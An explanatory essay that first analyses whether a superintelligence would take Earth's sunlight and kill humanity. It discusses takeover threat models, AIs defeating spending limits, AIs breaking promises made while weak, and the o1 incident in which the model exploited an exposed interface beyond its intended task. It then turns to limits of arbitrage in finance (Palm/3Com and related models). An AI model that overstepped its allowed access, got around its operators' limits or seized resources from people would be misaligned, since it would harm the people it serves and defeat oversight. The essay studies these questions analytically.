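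Suppose a superintelligence builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. To leave Earth its light, it would have to leave a gap. The cost is the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth:

(Earth's radius)² / (4 × distance to the Sun²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

That is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he doesn't give $77 to anyone who asks.

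Commenters objected that Arnault has given away about $100 million. But he chose the causes, which is Yudkowsky's point. Whether Arnault would spend $77 on a cookie depends much more on whether he wants it than on his wealth. Similarly, an AI that wanted to keep us alive wouldn't need a large Solar System to do it, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

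Earth's share of the Sun's output is also small only by comparison. It is about 170,000 terawatts, thousands of times as much power as humanity uses. Whether an AI would take it depends on how much the AI would gain from the energy and what it would have to give up to take it, not on how much other energy there is.

### What the argument assumes

Four premises lead from "the gain is positive" to "the AI will take it":

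1. The AI finds the option.
2. It always values having a little more of the resource.
3. It places no offsetting value on what would be lost.
4. Taking the gain costs less than the gain is worth.

Efficiency supplies only the first. An instrumentally efficient AI won't overlook an option that we can name, but it takes the option only if

value of the extra energy − value of what is lost − cost of taking it > 0,

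with everything measured by the AI's own preferences. Say the energy is worth 5 units and costs 1 to collect. An AI indifferent to humans comes out 4 ahead and takes it. An AI that values our survival at 6 would come out 2 behind, so it leaves the gap. Both are efficient.

### From many seekers to one mind

One of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting an AI to want all the sunlight is a comparison with humanity. He says plenty of people would walk past $20 in the street, but somebody would go after a billion dollars left unclaimed by a quirk in the market. That is true, but it depends on there being many people. If each of 8 billion people independently had a one-in-a-million chance of going after the money, about 8,000 of them would, while a single mind with the same chance would almost certainly leave it alone.

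Yudkowsky partly fills this gap by considering many AIs. He says that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. This supports a prediction about the most ambitious AI that anyone builds, but not about any particular one. The argument also requires that the other AIs be unable or unwilling to stop the ambitious one.

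He also suggests that a single AI could have many different wants. Training might produce a utility function with a hundred pieces, at least one of which could always benefit from a little more energy. If each piece had an independent 5 percent chance of always benefiting from more energy, the chance that at least one would is over 99 percent. But if each piece also had a 5 percent chance of favouring the survival of existing people, the AI would almost certainly have one of those too. We therefore can't tell what the AI would do from the number of pieces without some idea of which wants are common.

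His evidence from a real system is a 2024 incident with OpenAI's o1 model. In a computer-security exercise, the server that the model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a management interface that someone had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the server with a command that revealed the answer. This was impressive persistence by a single AI, but without it the model would have failed the whole task. We can't infer from this whether the model would have gone to the same trouble to do 0.1 percent better.

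### Wants that run out

An AI might also ignore a very small gain because it already has enough. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that some wants can be satisfied. A diver without air will fight to reach the surface, but people don't hoard oxygen. But a single insatiable want makes the whole set insatiable, however many of the others are satisfied. Even an AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could use more energy to make sure the car was red and to keep it from being repainted.

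This is right, but an AI can always want more without wanting it enough to act. Suppose the AI's doubt about the car halves with every hundredth of the Sun's output that it uses for defence. Once it uses nearly all of that output, adding Earth's share would reduce its doubt by only about 2.5 × 10⁻³⁸. Almost any disadvantage of taking that share, or the slightest concern for humans, would outweigh this gain. The sunlight argument therefore works only if the AI has a want that doesn't weaken as it gains resources, such as a wish for as many paperclips as possible.

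Games provide examples of both kinds of goal. Yudkowsky points out that Stockfish fights for every pawn, and that a version which gave one up when it was sure of winning would be harder to build. A commenter on his post offered the Go program AlphaGo as a contrasting example. In its games against itself, the winning side might be 2.5 points ahead with 20 moves left and finish only half a point ahead. AlphaGo's goal was to win by any margin, so the extra points didn't count towards it. Go programs trained to maximise their margin don't give points away like this.

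AI Impacts similarly notes that an AI with an easily satisfied utility function, or one that cares only about the near future, needn't want to control everything. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this restraint would last, partly because a lazy AI could build a harder-working one to do its job (*Can we just make it lazy?*).

A bounded goal would not guarantee our safety either. The AI would start its work on Earth, and might ruin the planet before it had enough. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives another motive: people who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a serious rival. An AI worried about that would gain much more from getting rid of us than a little sunlight.

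### A slight preference for our survival

Christiano thinks an AI might care about us a little. He argues that people devote well over a millionth of their resources to the interests of weaker creatures, so it is strange to be confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) estimates how much an AI would need to care about people to keep them alive. Keeping them alive would probably delay the AI's expansion into space by less than a month, so it would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The notes put the chance that an AI has some small motivation to keep people alive, and that this is enough, at around 70 percent, though this is a guess. It might not be enough if the AI were impatient or racing against other AIs.

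An AI that cares slightly about people may still be unwilling to spend a slight share of its resources on them. In a comment on the notes, a reader imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. It would lose as much by killing 8 billion people as by giving up 8 million stars, so it would give up the Sun to spare us. But suppose sparing us caused a delay that put a galaxy of 100 billion stars out of its reach. The AI would then lose 100 trillion units by sparing us and only 8 billion by killing us, even though the galaxy might be less than a billionth of everything it could reach. Redwood's estimate is reassuring only if the AI's concern for people grows with the resources within its reach.

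Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, arguing that an AI's other preferences would probably distort any concern it had for us. It might keep humans but edit them, much as people might remove painful parasites from nature. It might grant every human wish, including one that destroys everybody. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber us. Christiano replies that ordinary kindness includes noticing when the creature you are trying to help hates what you are doing.

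Neither side says that an AI that cared in the right way would have to give up too much to spare us. They disagree about how likely an AI is to care in that way, and greater efficiency wouldn't change how much it values what would be lost.

### Trade, force and bargains

Perhaps we could trade for our sunlight. The law of comparative advantage is an economic theorem that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more productive country needs 26 hours of work and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need 25 and 45 hours.

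The theorem compares trade with no trade, not with taking the other country's land, and it assumes that both countries go on existing. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay. To buy our sunlight, we would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than anything it could make with the same light, and that it couldn't get elsewhere for less.

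Taking the light by force would have drawbacks too, since people would resist and other AIs might stop trusting an AI that attacked its makers. One commenter said that the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but doesn't, because it would gain even less than the little it would lose. Another answered that an AI with advanced enough technology would lose almost nothing by killing us. The gain might also be larger than it looks, since an AI that expands sooner can reach more stars before the expansion of the universe carries them away. So a small gain makes peace more attractive only if the losses from fighting don't shrink along with it.

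David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a stranger bargain. If humanity does manage to build a superintelligence that shares its values, it should later simulate many young AIs that have just taken over a world. Any that spared their humans would receive ten real planets. An AI that took over our world would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. If *p* is the probability that it is, and it values every planet equally, giving up Earth is worthwhile when

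10 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is more than 1 in 11. The AI needn't care about us at all.

Soares objects that worlds in which humanity succeeds may be too rare to make such a bargain credible. If we are 75 lucky coin flips away from success, the survivors could hardly offer enough to get us a single star. Matolcsi doesn't think our chances are nearly that low. He also expects the bargain to work better on an AI with a bounded goal, which would gain little from one more planet and lose a great deal if someone switched it off. But it would be rash to rely on the bargain, because it depends on a probability that a superintelligence could estimate much better than we can.

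An ordinary agreement made while the AI is still weak has a simpler flaw. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the same supplement, argues that people can't tell whether an AI would keep its word once it became a superintelligence. If they would release a liar as readily as an honest AI, the AI gains nothing by being honest and has no reason to give up even a small amount later. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill favours paying AIs and building institutions that would let people make credible contracts with them. This approach seems most promising while people can still enforce the contracts.

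### A restriction that costs 0.1 percent

Suppose an AI runs a factory that could make a million paperclips a year, and a spending limit reduces this by 1,000, or 0.1 percent. That fraction is about two million times the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Whether the AI would defeat the limit depends on the same four premises.

An efficient AI won't overlook any way around the limit that we can name. But if its goal is to fill an order for 900,000 paperclips, the extra 1,000 are worth nothing to it. If it wants as many as possible but would give up 2,000 to stay within its rules, it will comply. It will also comply if the effort and the risk of getting caught outweigh the gain of 1,000 paperclips.

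Developers can train an AI directly to respect a limit and then test whether it does, so a preference for complying may be easier to produce than the right kind of concern for humanity. But that preference may be too weak once the AI has more to gain from breaking the limit. If the factory grows until it could make a billion paperclips, 0.1 percent of that is a million, and a willingness to give up 2,000 is no longer enough to keep the AI within the limit.

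The two cases also differ in what happens if the AI does nothing special. An AI that is enclosing the Sun has to depart from its plan to spare Earth, because someone has to design the gap and keep it open. An AI working within a spending limit has to do something extra to defeat it. Let *h* be the cost of dealing with a special case. Then the AI

- spares Earth if the value it places on us is greater than the value of the light plus *h*;
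- defeats the limit if the gain is greater than the other costs plus *h*.

A larger *h* makes an AI less likely to spare Earth but more likely to keep to the spending limit. Redwood Research describes how human organisations are poor at carrying out tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even when these take few resources, and how an AI might likewise care about us slightly but never get around to saving us. The same neglect would keep it from trying to get around a restriction. One can therefore consistently expect a superintelligence to take Earth's sunlight and to ignore some small gains from breaking rules.

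How much protection this gives depends on the restriction. If a bank enforces the spending limit, the limit holds until the AI acts to get around it. But if the AI has an instruction not to visit certain websites, it has to check each address before it acts, so complying takes extra work and the AI can break the rule through carelessness. An AI that compares complete plans from scratch may have no default. It would treat the plan that respects the limit and the plan that defeats it as two options, and *h* would protect the limit only if the second plan took more effort to carry out.

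## Mispricings that survive because correcting them is risky or costly

An AI may leave a spending limit alone because it would lose more than it gained by getting around it. Some mispricings survive for the same reason. Risks, costs and shortages of capital can stop traders from correcting a price, and economists call these obstacles limits to arbitrage. Because of them, even a widely reported mispricing can persist, as happened in March 2000 with the shares of two American technology companies, 3Com and Palm.

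### Palm and 3Com

3Com sold computer networking equipment and owned Palm, which made handheld computers. On 2 March 2000 it sold about 5 percent of Palm to the public, and it had announced that it would give the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, explain that shareholders would receive about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least 1.525 times as much as a Palm share, and should have cost more because its owner would also keep a stake in the rest of 3Com, which was profitable and held over $10 a share in cash and securities.

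Palm ended its first day of trading at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have cost at least $145. Instead it cost $81.81, down from $104.13 the day before. The two prices implied that the rest of 3Com was worth minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion in all. A negative value makes no sense, because shareholders can't lose more than they put in. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* discussed the discrepancy the next day, but it lasted about two months.

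This error is visible without a theory of fair returns, so the joint-hypothesis problem hardly arises. The way to profit also looks obvious. A trader buys one 3Com share for $81.81, borrows 1.525 Palm shares, sells them for $145 and keeps the $63 difference. When 3Com distributes its Palm shares, she repays the lender with the ones she receives and still owns her stake in the rest of 3Com, which cost her nothing.

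Palm shares were hard to borrow. 3Com couldn't lend its 95 percent because it hadn't registered those shares for public sale. Many of the others belonged to individuals, who are less likely than institutions to lend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the brokers and institutions that controlled much of the stock had generally agreed not to lend it straight away. By mid-March, short sales amounted to only about 19 percent of the shares on the market. By July they amounted to 148 percent, which is possible because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. Borrowing a share then cost about 35 percent of its price a year.

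A trader could also use options to bet against Palm without borrowing shares. She would buy the right to sell Palm shares at a fixed price on a later date, and sell someone else the right to buy them at that price. On 17 March a Palm share cost $55.25, but selling one through November options brought in the equivalent of only $39.12. Lamont and Thaler calculated that, at Palm's market price that day, the rest of 3Com had an implied value of minus $16.26 a share. At the price available through six-month options, the implied value was plus $1.56, so the huge gross gain had more or less disappeared after costs.

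Palm's price was therefore wrong but almost impossible to exploit. Lamont made some money on these trades himself in the few weeks when options prices left a gap, but he and Thaler suspect that a few million dollars' worth of trading would have closed it.

### How large a gap can remain

Gromb and Vayanos (2010), in *Limits of Arbitrage*, use a simple model to show how risk and short-selling costs determine the size of the gap. It has two assets. Some outside investors insist on buying asset A, whatever it costs. Asset B has a related payoff and its price is right. Traders sell A short and buy B as a hedge, so that if A's payoff turns out high, B's probably will too and will cover part of the loss. The price of A is then

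price = expected payoff + *a* × σ² × (1 − ρ²) × *u* + *c*.

Here

- *a* is the traders' risk aversion, which determines how much extra profit they require for taking on risk;
- σ² is the variance of A's payoff;
- ρ is the correlation between the payoffs of A and B, so 1 − ρ² is the fraction of A's variance that the hedge can't remove;
- *u* is the demand shock, meaning the number of shares that the outside investors want;
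- *c* is the cost of selling one share short, which applies only when *u* is positive.

The formula follows from the compensation a trader needs to short one more share. Variance grows with the square of a position, so each extra share adds more risk than the one before. If she is already short *x* shares, she needs about *a* × σ² × (1 − ρ²) × *x* for the added risk of shorting another, plus *c*. She keeps selling until that total equals the gap between the price and the expected payoff. The outside investors want *u* shares and the traders must supply them all, so the price must rise until the traders are willing to be short *u* shares in total.

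Suppose the expected payoff is $100, *a* × σ² is 1 and the outside investors want 4 shares. A hedge with a correlation of 0.9 leaves 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the variance, so without a short-selling cost the price is 100 + 0.19 × 4 = $100.76. The table also covers other hedges and a short-selling cost of $2.

| Hedge | Price with no short-selling cost | Price with a cost of $2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ρ = 0) | $104.00 | $106.00 |
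| Good (ρ = 0.9) | $100.76 | $102.76 |
| Perfect (ρ = 1) | $100.00 | $102.00 |

When traders have a perfect substitute for the shares, they bear no risk, so the gap between price and value doesn't depend on how many shares the outside investors want. The gap is zero if short selling is free and $2 if it costs $2 a share. A mispricing can therefore persist if it is no larger than the cost of correcting it. Even an observer who is certain that the price is $2 too high has no better trade to suggest, because shorting another share would yield no net gain.

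Lamont and Thaler point out that short-selling costs explain why nobody corrects a price that is too high, but someone also has to be willing to pay that price. These costs deter traders only from correcting overpricing. If the outside investors wanted to sell 4 shares instead of buying 4, the price with the good hedge would be $99.24 with or without the short-selling cost, because the traders would be buying. We should therefore expect overpricing to be larger and more common than underpricing, as in Boomville, where nobody could sell the houses short.

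Palm fits the bottom row of the table fairly well, except that its short-selling cost was a fee that built up over time. The $63 discrepancy came to about $41 for each Palm share. A fee of 35 percent a year on a $95 share would cost about $25 over the nine months to December, when 3Com planned to finish handing over the shares. That is well short of $41, but Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, report fees as high as 60 percent a year, which would come to about $43. In March, nobody knew what the fee would be or how long they would have to pay it. The lender could also demand the shares back at any time, perhaps just after their price had jumped.

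### Whether Palm's buyers made a mistake

Cherkes and colleagues go further and argue that Palm's price made sense. The owner of a publicly traded Palm share could lend it and collect the fee, but nobody could lend the shares that 3Com still held. In today's money,

price of a Palm share = expected lending fees until the handover + value of a share delivered at the handover.

In an example from Cherkes and colleagues, a Palm share costs $100, of which $28 is the value of a year's lending fees. A Palm share held by 3Com is then worth only $72, so multiplying the market price by 1.525 greatly overstates what 3Com's shareholders will receive. There was also a risk that 3Com would cancel the handover. Once Cherkes and colleagues allow for the fees and this risk, the rest of 3Com always has a positive value.

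Lamont and Thaler had already answered part of this argument. When a short seller borrows a share and sells it, the buyer becomes a new owner. However many times shares are lent, the number held by owners who are not lending them always equals the number issued. At the peak, people who received no lending fees therefore owned $2.5 billion worth of Palm, which leaves open the question of why they paid so much.

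Cherkes and colleagues accept that this puzzle remains. They suggest that Palm's owners may have doubted the handover would happen. That would be a reason not to buy 3Com instead, but it wouldn't explain why they didn't buy Palm through options. Buying through options didn't depend on 3Com, and on 17 March it was 23 percent cheaper than buying the shares and keeping them until November. Some of Palm's buyers probably made a mistake, and the high cost of borrowing shares kept better-informed traders from correcting it.

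### Trades that never pay off

Palm's mispricing eventually disappeared, but not all do. In *Limited Arbitrage in Equity Markets*, Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford (2002) examined 82 cases between 1985 and 2000 in which a company was worth less than its stake in another listed company. In about 30 percent of them, the link between the two companies ended before the prices converged.

The figure depends on how one measures the discrepancy. The simplest method compares the stake with the market value of the company that owns it. By that measure, 66 cases had ended by December 2000, and 18 of those had never converged. A method that also counts the owner's other assets and debts gives 27 out of 77. Takeovers caused 14 of the 18 failures. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the other four to delisting, in which the owner's shares stopped trading on the exchange. Some owners, for example, had pledged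 their stake as security for debts, then fell behind on payments and lost it.

A takeover bid for the smaller company can cause losses because the trader has shorted it. In November 1999, Cordant Technologies was worth less than its holding in Howmet International, so a trader would have bought Cordant and shorted Howmet. Then Cordant offered to buy the rest of Howmet, Howmet's share price jumped, and the trader would have lost 25 percent in a day. Howmet's board later rejected the offer, and another company bid for both firms. A trader with the money and nerve to keep the position would have made 35 percent in about four months.

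A large and obvious mispricing can survive if the trade that would correct it fails 30 percent of the time. Suppose the trade earns 20 percent if the prices converge and loses 40 percent if they don't. The expected gain is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2 percent, and a trader could easily earn more than that by leaving the money in the bank for a year.

Traders also didn't know how long they would have to wait. Half the trades lasted 92 days or less, but the longest lasted 2,796. If borrowing shares costs 100 percent a year, a week costs about 2 percent, which is well worth paying to correct a 25 percent error, but six months costs 50 percent. The gap could also widen before it closed, which might bankrupt a trader who had borrowed money, even if she was eventually right.

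Lamont and Thaler blame the persistence of these errors on the difficulty of short selling, whereas Mitchell and colleagues mostly blame imperfect information. Mitchell and colleagues had data on the cost of borrowing shares in 24 of the smaller companies, and it was often affordable. Short sellers normally receive some interest on the cash they leave with the lender, and only six of the 24 companies' shares ever required them to pay instead. Mitchell and colleagues also found that prices moved sharply when an owner announced a date for handing over its shares, or said that the tax authorities had approved the plan. Such news typically removed nearly all of any remaining discrepancy, although no more shares had become available to borrow.

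That is good evidence that uncertainty held traders back, but it doesn't rule out borrowing costs as a cause. Once the date is firm, short sellers also know when they can stop paying the fee. If a trader expects to pay 50 percent a year for six months and then learns that she will pay it for only one month, her expected cost falls from 25 percent to about 4 percent, even though the annual rate hasn't changed.

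Learning about these trades was itself expensive. Mitchell and colleagues found fewer than 100 cases in 16 years, and the smaller companies usually had few shares on the market. Anyone considering a fund to exploit them would have had to guess from a handful of past cases how often such trades fail. Many people may have sensibly decided not to look, like the trader who would have had to spend $25,000 on research to earn $21,000.

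### The cost of holding a risky position

Pontiff (2006), in *Costly arbitrage and the myth of idiosyncratic risk*, divides the costs of arbitrage into transaction costs and holding costs. A trader pays transaction costs, such as a broker's commission, when she buys or sells. Holding costs, such as the fee for borrowing shares, build up for as long as she keeps the position. Pontiff argues that risk is also a holding cost, including idiosyncratic risk, which is the part of a share's movement that no hedge removes.

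Pontiff argues that idiosyncratic risk matters even to traders who spread their money over many positions, and he calls the common belief that it doesn't a myth. The model of Gromb and Vayanos helps to show why. Suppose one trader does all the short selling in the example with a price of $100.76. The gap is 76 cents, and each share she is already short adds 19 cents to the risk cost of the next, so she stops at 0.76 / 0.19 = 4 shares. If she finds ten gaps like this one, with unrelated risks, her best choice is to short 4 shares in each. She expects ten times the profit, but she does no more than before to correct any one price.

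If ten equally cautious traders shared the original trade, each would short 0.4 shares and the gap would shrink to 7.6 cents. Sharing a risk among more traders therefore reduces the mispricing, but a single trader doesn't reduce it by taking on many different risks. This assumes, as the model does, that a trader's caution doesn't depend on her wealth. Mitchell and colleagues are more optimistic about diversification. They think the random failures in their sample would not deter a trader who also held other investments, though they add that traders often specialise because information is costly.

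Risk can also sustain a price gap between shares that are almost perfect substitutes. In a dual-listed company, as Royal Dutch and Shell once were, two firms agree to share their income as if they were one, but their shares trade separately. In *The risk and return of arbitrage in dual-listed companies*, de Jong, van Dijk and Rosenthal found that the average gap between actual and theoretical prices ranged from about 4 percent to almost 12 percent, depending on the pair, and that gaps occasionally reached 40 percent. They attribute the gaps to idiosyncratic risk, which deters traders who have limited capital and can't wait indefinitely. The perfect substitutes in Gromb and Vayanos's model pay out on a known date, when any gap must close. Dual-listed shares have no such date, so a trader who needs to sell next year depends on what others will pay then.

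### How much these costs explain

If risk deters investors from correcting mispricings, the errors should be larger among shares whose risk is harder to hedge. Alon Brav, J. B. Heaton and Si Li tested this in *The Limits of the Limits of Arbitrage* (2010). They took several well-known patterns in share returns that other economists had attributed to irrational investors, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep doing well. They then checked whether these patterns were stronger among shares with more movement that general market factors didn't explain.

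For shares that seemed overpriced, such as recent losers and companies with disappointing earnings, the patterns were indeed stronger. But Brav, Heaton and Li found no support for the idea among shares that seemed underpriced, such as recent winners and companies with surprisingly good earnings. This makes it hard to explain every odd pattern in prices by limits to arbitrage. If risk isn't stopping traders from buying these shares, perhaps they aren't underpriced, and their high returns are fair pay for some risk that economists haven't measured properly.

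Stambaugh, Yu and Yuan (2015), in *Arbitrage Asymmetry and the Idiosyncratic Volatility Puzzle*, reached a less sceptical conclusion. They combined 11 patterns to judge which shares were overpriced and which underpriced. The more erratic shares had lower subsequent returns among those that were overpriced, as expected if risk had let their prices rise too far, and higher subsequent returns among those that were underpriced. Risk therefore seemed to hinder the correction of both kinds of error, but the effect was stronger for overpricing, especially in shares that were hard to short. The two studies disagree about underpriced shares, but both find that overpricing is less readily corrected, as the model predicts when short selling is costly.

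Clear-cut cases are rare, which is another reason for scepticism. Lamont and Thaler searched for every case like Palm's from 1995 to 2000 and found 18 companies that had sold part of a subsidiary and promised to give away the rest. Only six had an unmistakably negative implied value, and all six subsidiaries were technology companies that went public during a boom. Most shares are also cheap to borrow. Cherkes and colleagues cite Gene D'Avolio's count for 2000, in which fewer than 1 percent of the shares on loan were so scarce that borrowers paid more than they received in interest.

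Lamont and Thaler reply that these should have been the easiest prices in the market to get right, since spotting the error only required multiplying by 1.5. If traders couldn't correct Palm's price, they may also have failed to correct the prices of other internet companies, whose true value nobody could check. That is plausible for shares that are hard to borrow or very risky to bet against. But Palm is a weak basis for estimating how common such errors are, because Lamont and Thaler looked for extreme cases, and the shortage of shares that made Palm's error possible was unusual.

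More recent evidence suggests that these mispricings continued after the technology boom. In *Law of One Price Violation in Parent-Subsidiary Relations*, Anderson and Jansen (2025) found that American companies can still be worth less than their stake in a subsidiary for long periods, and that a trader could have profited from the difference. If so, the known costs don't fully explain these gaps, and part of the remainder may compensate traders for the risk that the prices never converge.

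Traders can sometimes avoid these costs. In *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, Alexander Ljungqvist and Wenlan Qian describe small investors who spend heavily on investigating companies they think are overvalued. They don't have enough money to push the price down by short selling, and may be able to borrow only a few shares, so they take a small short position and publish their evidence. If it is convincing, the existing owners sell, and they can do so without borrowing shares. The costs of short selling therefore keep a price wrong only when short selling is the only way to correct it. But publishing the evidence works only if the owners don't already know and understand it. It would probably have done little in Palm's case, because newspapers had explained the error the day after the shares began trading.

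## Mispricings that survive because traders lack capital or time

A trade can bankrupt someone even if it is certain to make money in the end. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) illustrates this with futures contracts on German government bonds, which traded in both London and Frankfurt. Suppose the two contracts are identical, but the London one costs 240,000 German marks and the Frankfurt one costs 245,000. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt will end up 5,000 marks better off whatever happens to German bonds, because the contracts must be worth the same when they expire.

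She doesn't get the DM5,000 at the start, though. The exchanges require deposits of DM6,500 in total, and they collect money from whoever is losing as prices move. If the Frankfurt price jumps to DM250,000 while the London price stays the same, she owes the Frankfurt exchange DM5,000. If she began with DM10,000, she has only DM3,500 left after the deposits, so she can't pay and has to close both contracts. She loses half her money on a trade that would have earned her DM5,000 if she could have waited.

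### Investors who see only the losses

A trader with a large fortune of her own would welcome the wider gap and trade more, but most professional traders use other people's money. Shleifer and Vishny say that "brains and resources are separated" in this situation, and they modeled how this affects prices.

The model has one asset, whose true value is V, and three dates. Some of its buyers are noise traders, the economists' term for people who trade for reasons unrelated to an asset's true value. Here they are too pessimistic and spend only V − S on the asset. Informed traders know the true value and spend some of their funds, F, on it too. The asset's total price must equal what the two groups spend, so if the informed traders invest everything,

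price = V − S + F.

At date 3 everybody learns the true value and the price goes to V. At date 2, however, the noise traders may either recover from their pessimism or become more pessimistic. If they become more pessimistic, the informed traders lose money. Their investors don't understand the strategy and judge it by its returns, so they withdraw some of what remains. For informed traders who had invested everything,

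F₂ = F₁ × (1 − *a* × fraction lost).

If *a* is 1, the funds shrink only by the amount lost. If *a* is 1.2, a 10 percent loss shrinks them by 12 percent.

In Shleifer and Vishny's example, V is 1, *a* is 1.2, and the informed traders start with 0.2. Pessimism is 0.3 at date 1, so the price is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. Pessimism then deepens to 0.4. The price would be 0.8 if the informed traders still had 0.2 to invest, but they have lost money and have less to invest, which lowers the price further and adds to their losses. The price settles at 0.7636, about 15 percent below 0.9. Because *a* is 1.2, that loss shrinks their funds by about 18 percent, to 0.1636, which gives the price of 1 − 0.4 + 0.1636 = 0.7636.

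The table applies the same formula to other responses by investors.

| How investors respond to losses | Funds at date 2 | Price at date 2 | Sure return by date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the lost money | 0.2000 | 0.8000 | 25% |
| Neither add nor withdraw (*a* = 1) | 0.1714 | 0.7714 | 30% |
| Withdraw a little (*a* = 1.2) | 0.1636 | 0.7636 | 31% |
| Withdraw more (*a* = 2) | 0.1200 | 0.7200 | 39% |
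| Withdraw everything (*a* = 3) | 0 | 0.6000 | 67% |

In the original example, withdrawals lower the price less than the losses themselves do, since it would fall to 0.7714 even if no investor took money out. But withdrawals change what the informed traders do. The traders keep all their shares when *a* is 1 but sell about 4 percent of them when *a* is 1.2, even though the possible profit is then at its highest and anyone who buys at that price is sure to earn 31 percent.

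The investors aren't necessarily being foolish. A loss may mean that the noise traders have become more pessimistic, or it may mean that the person managing the money is no good, and investors can't tell which. (Operators who control an AI's computing budget could face a similar choice when its plan seems to be failing.)

The possibility of deeper pessimism can also lower the price at date 1. Money invested at 0.9 earns 11 percent by date 3. If the informed traders hold cash instead and the price falls to 0.7636, they can then earn 31 percent, 20 points more. If the price recovers, they miss the 11 percent. Holding some cash is therefore worthwhile once the chance of deeper pessimism exceeds about 35 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, they invest only 0.1743 at date 1 and the price is 0.8743 instead of 0.9.

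Shleifer and Vishny's argument that withdrawals make prices less accurate applies to extreme errors, when most of the traders who know a market have already committed their money. Outsiders may have plenty of capital, but they don't know the market. If a price recovers gradually, the early profits can instead attract more money and speed up the rest of the correction.

### Why traders don't explain the opportunity

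Some banks could understand a trader's strategy if she explained it. But Kondo and Papanikolaou point out in *Financial Relationships and the Limits to Arbitrage* that such a bank could then use it, because the law doesn't protect trading ideas. The bank's main reason not to steal one is that other traders would stop doing business with it.

If this future business is worth $50 million to the bank, the bank will leave a $10 million idea alone but steal one worth $100 million. Traders expect this, so they keep their best ideas secret and carry them out with whatever money they have. This explains why a secret opportunity might attract too little capital, but it doesn't explain an error like Palm's, which was in the newspapers.

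### Arranging the capital in advance

A fund that fears withdrawals can restrict them in advance. Shleifer and Vishny thought such restrictions were uncommon because investors don't want to be stuck with a bad manager. *Overcoming limits of arbitrage* (Hombert and Thesmar, 2014) adds this choice to Shleifer and Vishny's model. In the new version, funds can accept lower fees in exchange for more secure capital, and they do this most in markets where prices could fall furthest.

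They then examined hedge funds from 1994 to 2007. About 22 percent of their yearly observations came from funds that locked up new money, typically for a year. In 42 percent of the observations, the notice period and the time between withdrawal dates totaled at least three months. After a year in which a fund earned less than the return on safe government debt, withdrawals rose by 13.4 percent of assets at funds with shorter waits, but by only 9.6 percent at funds with longer ones.

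The funds with longer waits also recovered better after a bad year. Their returns the next year were 1.4 percentage points higher than they would otherwise have been, while returns at the other funds were 3.9 points lower. After a very good year, the restrictions made no clear difference. The model predicts this, because a fund that has just done well doesn't face withdrawals.

The difference of 5.3 points doesn't measure the effect of the restrictions. Hombert and Thesmar reason that funds choose tighter restrictions when their trades are more likely to fall sharply and rebound, so those funds might have recovered better anyway. In monthly data, funds with longer waits did worse after a bad month, which they attribute to how funds with hard-to-sell assets report their returns. Still, the evidence shows that many funds protect themselves, and that Shleifer and Vishny's problem depends partly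 on how a fund chooses to raise money. The protection is incomplete, since withdrawals fell by only about a quarter and an agreement with investors doesn't stop a lender from demanding repayment.

### Borrowing against each half of a trade

Lenders can keep a price wrong even when the trade that would correct it has no risk. Gromb and Vayanos show this with two assets, A and B, that always pay the same amount as each other. Suppose each will pay between $80 and $120, with an average of $100, and outside investors insist on buying 1,000 shares of A. Traders can supply those shares by shorting A and buying B.

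Whoever lends the shares of A wants $120 in cash as security for each one, because that is the most it could turn out to be worth. Whoever lends money to buy B will advance only $80 a share, because B could be worth as little as that. If both assets cost $100, the traders must therefore put up a margin of $20 of their own money for each share they short and each share they buy. They can keep the two prices equal only if

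wealth ≥ 2 × shares demanded × margin,

which here comes to $40,000.

Suppose they have only $30,000. The price of A then has to rise to $110 before they can afford to supply all 1,000 shares. Each share they short now brings in $110 towards the $120 security, so they need $10 for A and $20 for B. The two identical assets differ in price by $10, and the traders earn a riskless 33 percent on their money. They would trade more, but nobody will lend them enough.

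The limit depends on the assumption that different lenders finance the two halves of the trade. A single lender financing both could see that a gain on one would offset any loss on the other, and would have no reason to require so much collateral.

Borrowing limits can also make a mispricing grow. When an asset's price falls, traders who own it may have to sell some to satisfy their lenders, which lowers the price further. They may also sell unrelated assets, which spreads the fall to markets where nothing else has changed.

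### Errors with no closing date

The German futures contracts had an expiry date, so a trader at least knew how long she would have to stay solvent. Shares don't expire, and Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed in 1990 how much difference this could make.

Suppose an asset pays exactly $5 a year forever, while bank deposits pay 5 percent. The asset should cost $100. But if every trader has to sell after a year, each cares about next year's price, which depends on the mood of the noise traders. If the other traders expect the price to swing, they won't bet heavily on it returning to $100, and without their bets the noise traders' moods do make it swing. Economists call this noise-trader risk, and it is the only risk here because the asset's payments are certain.

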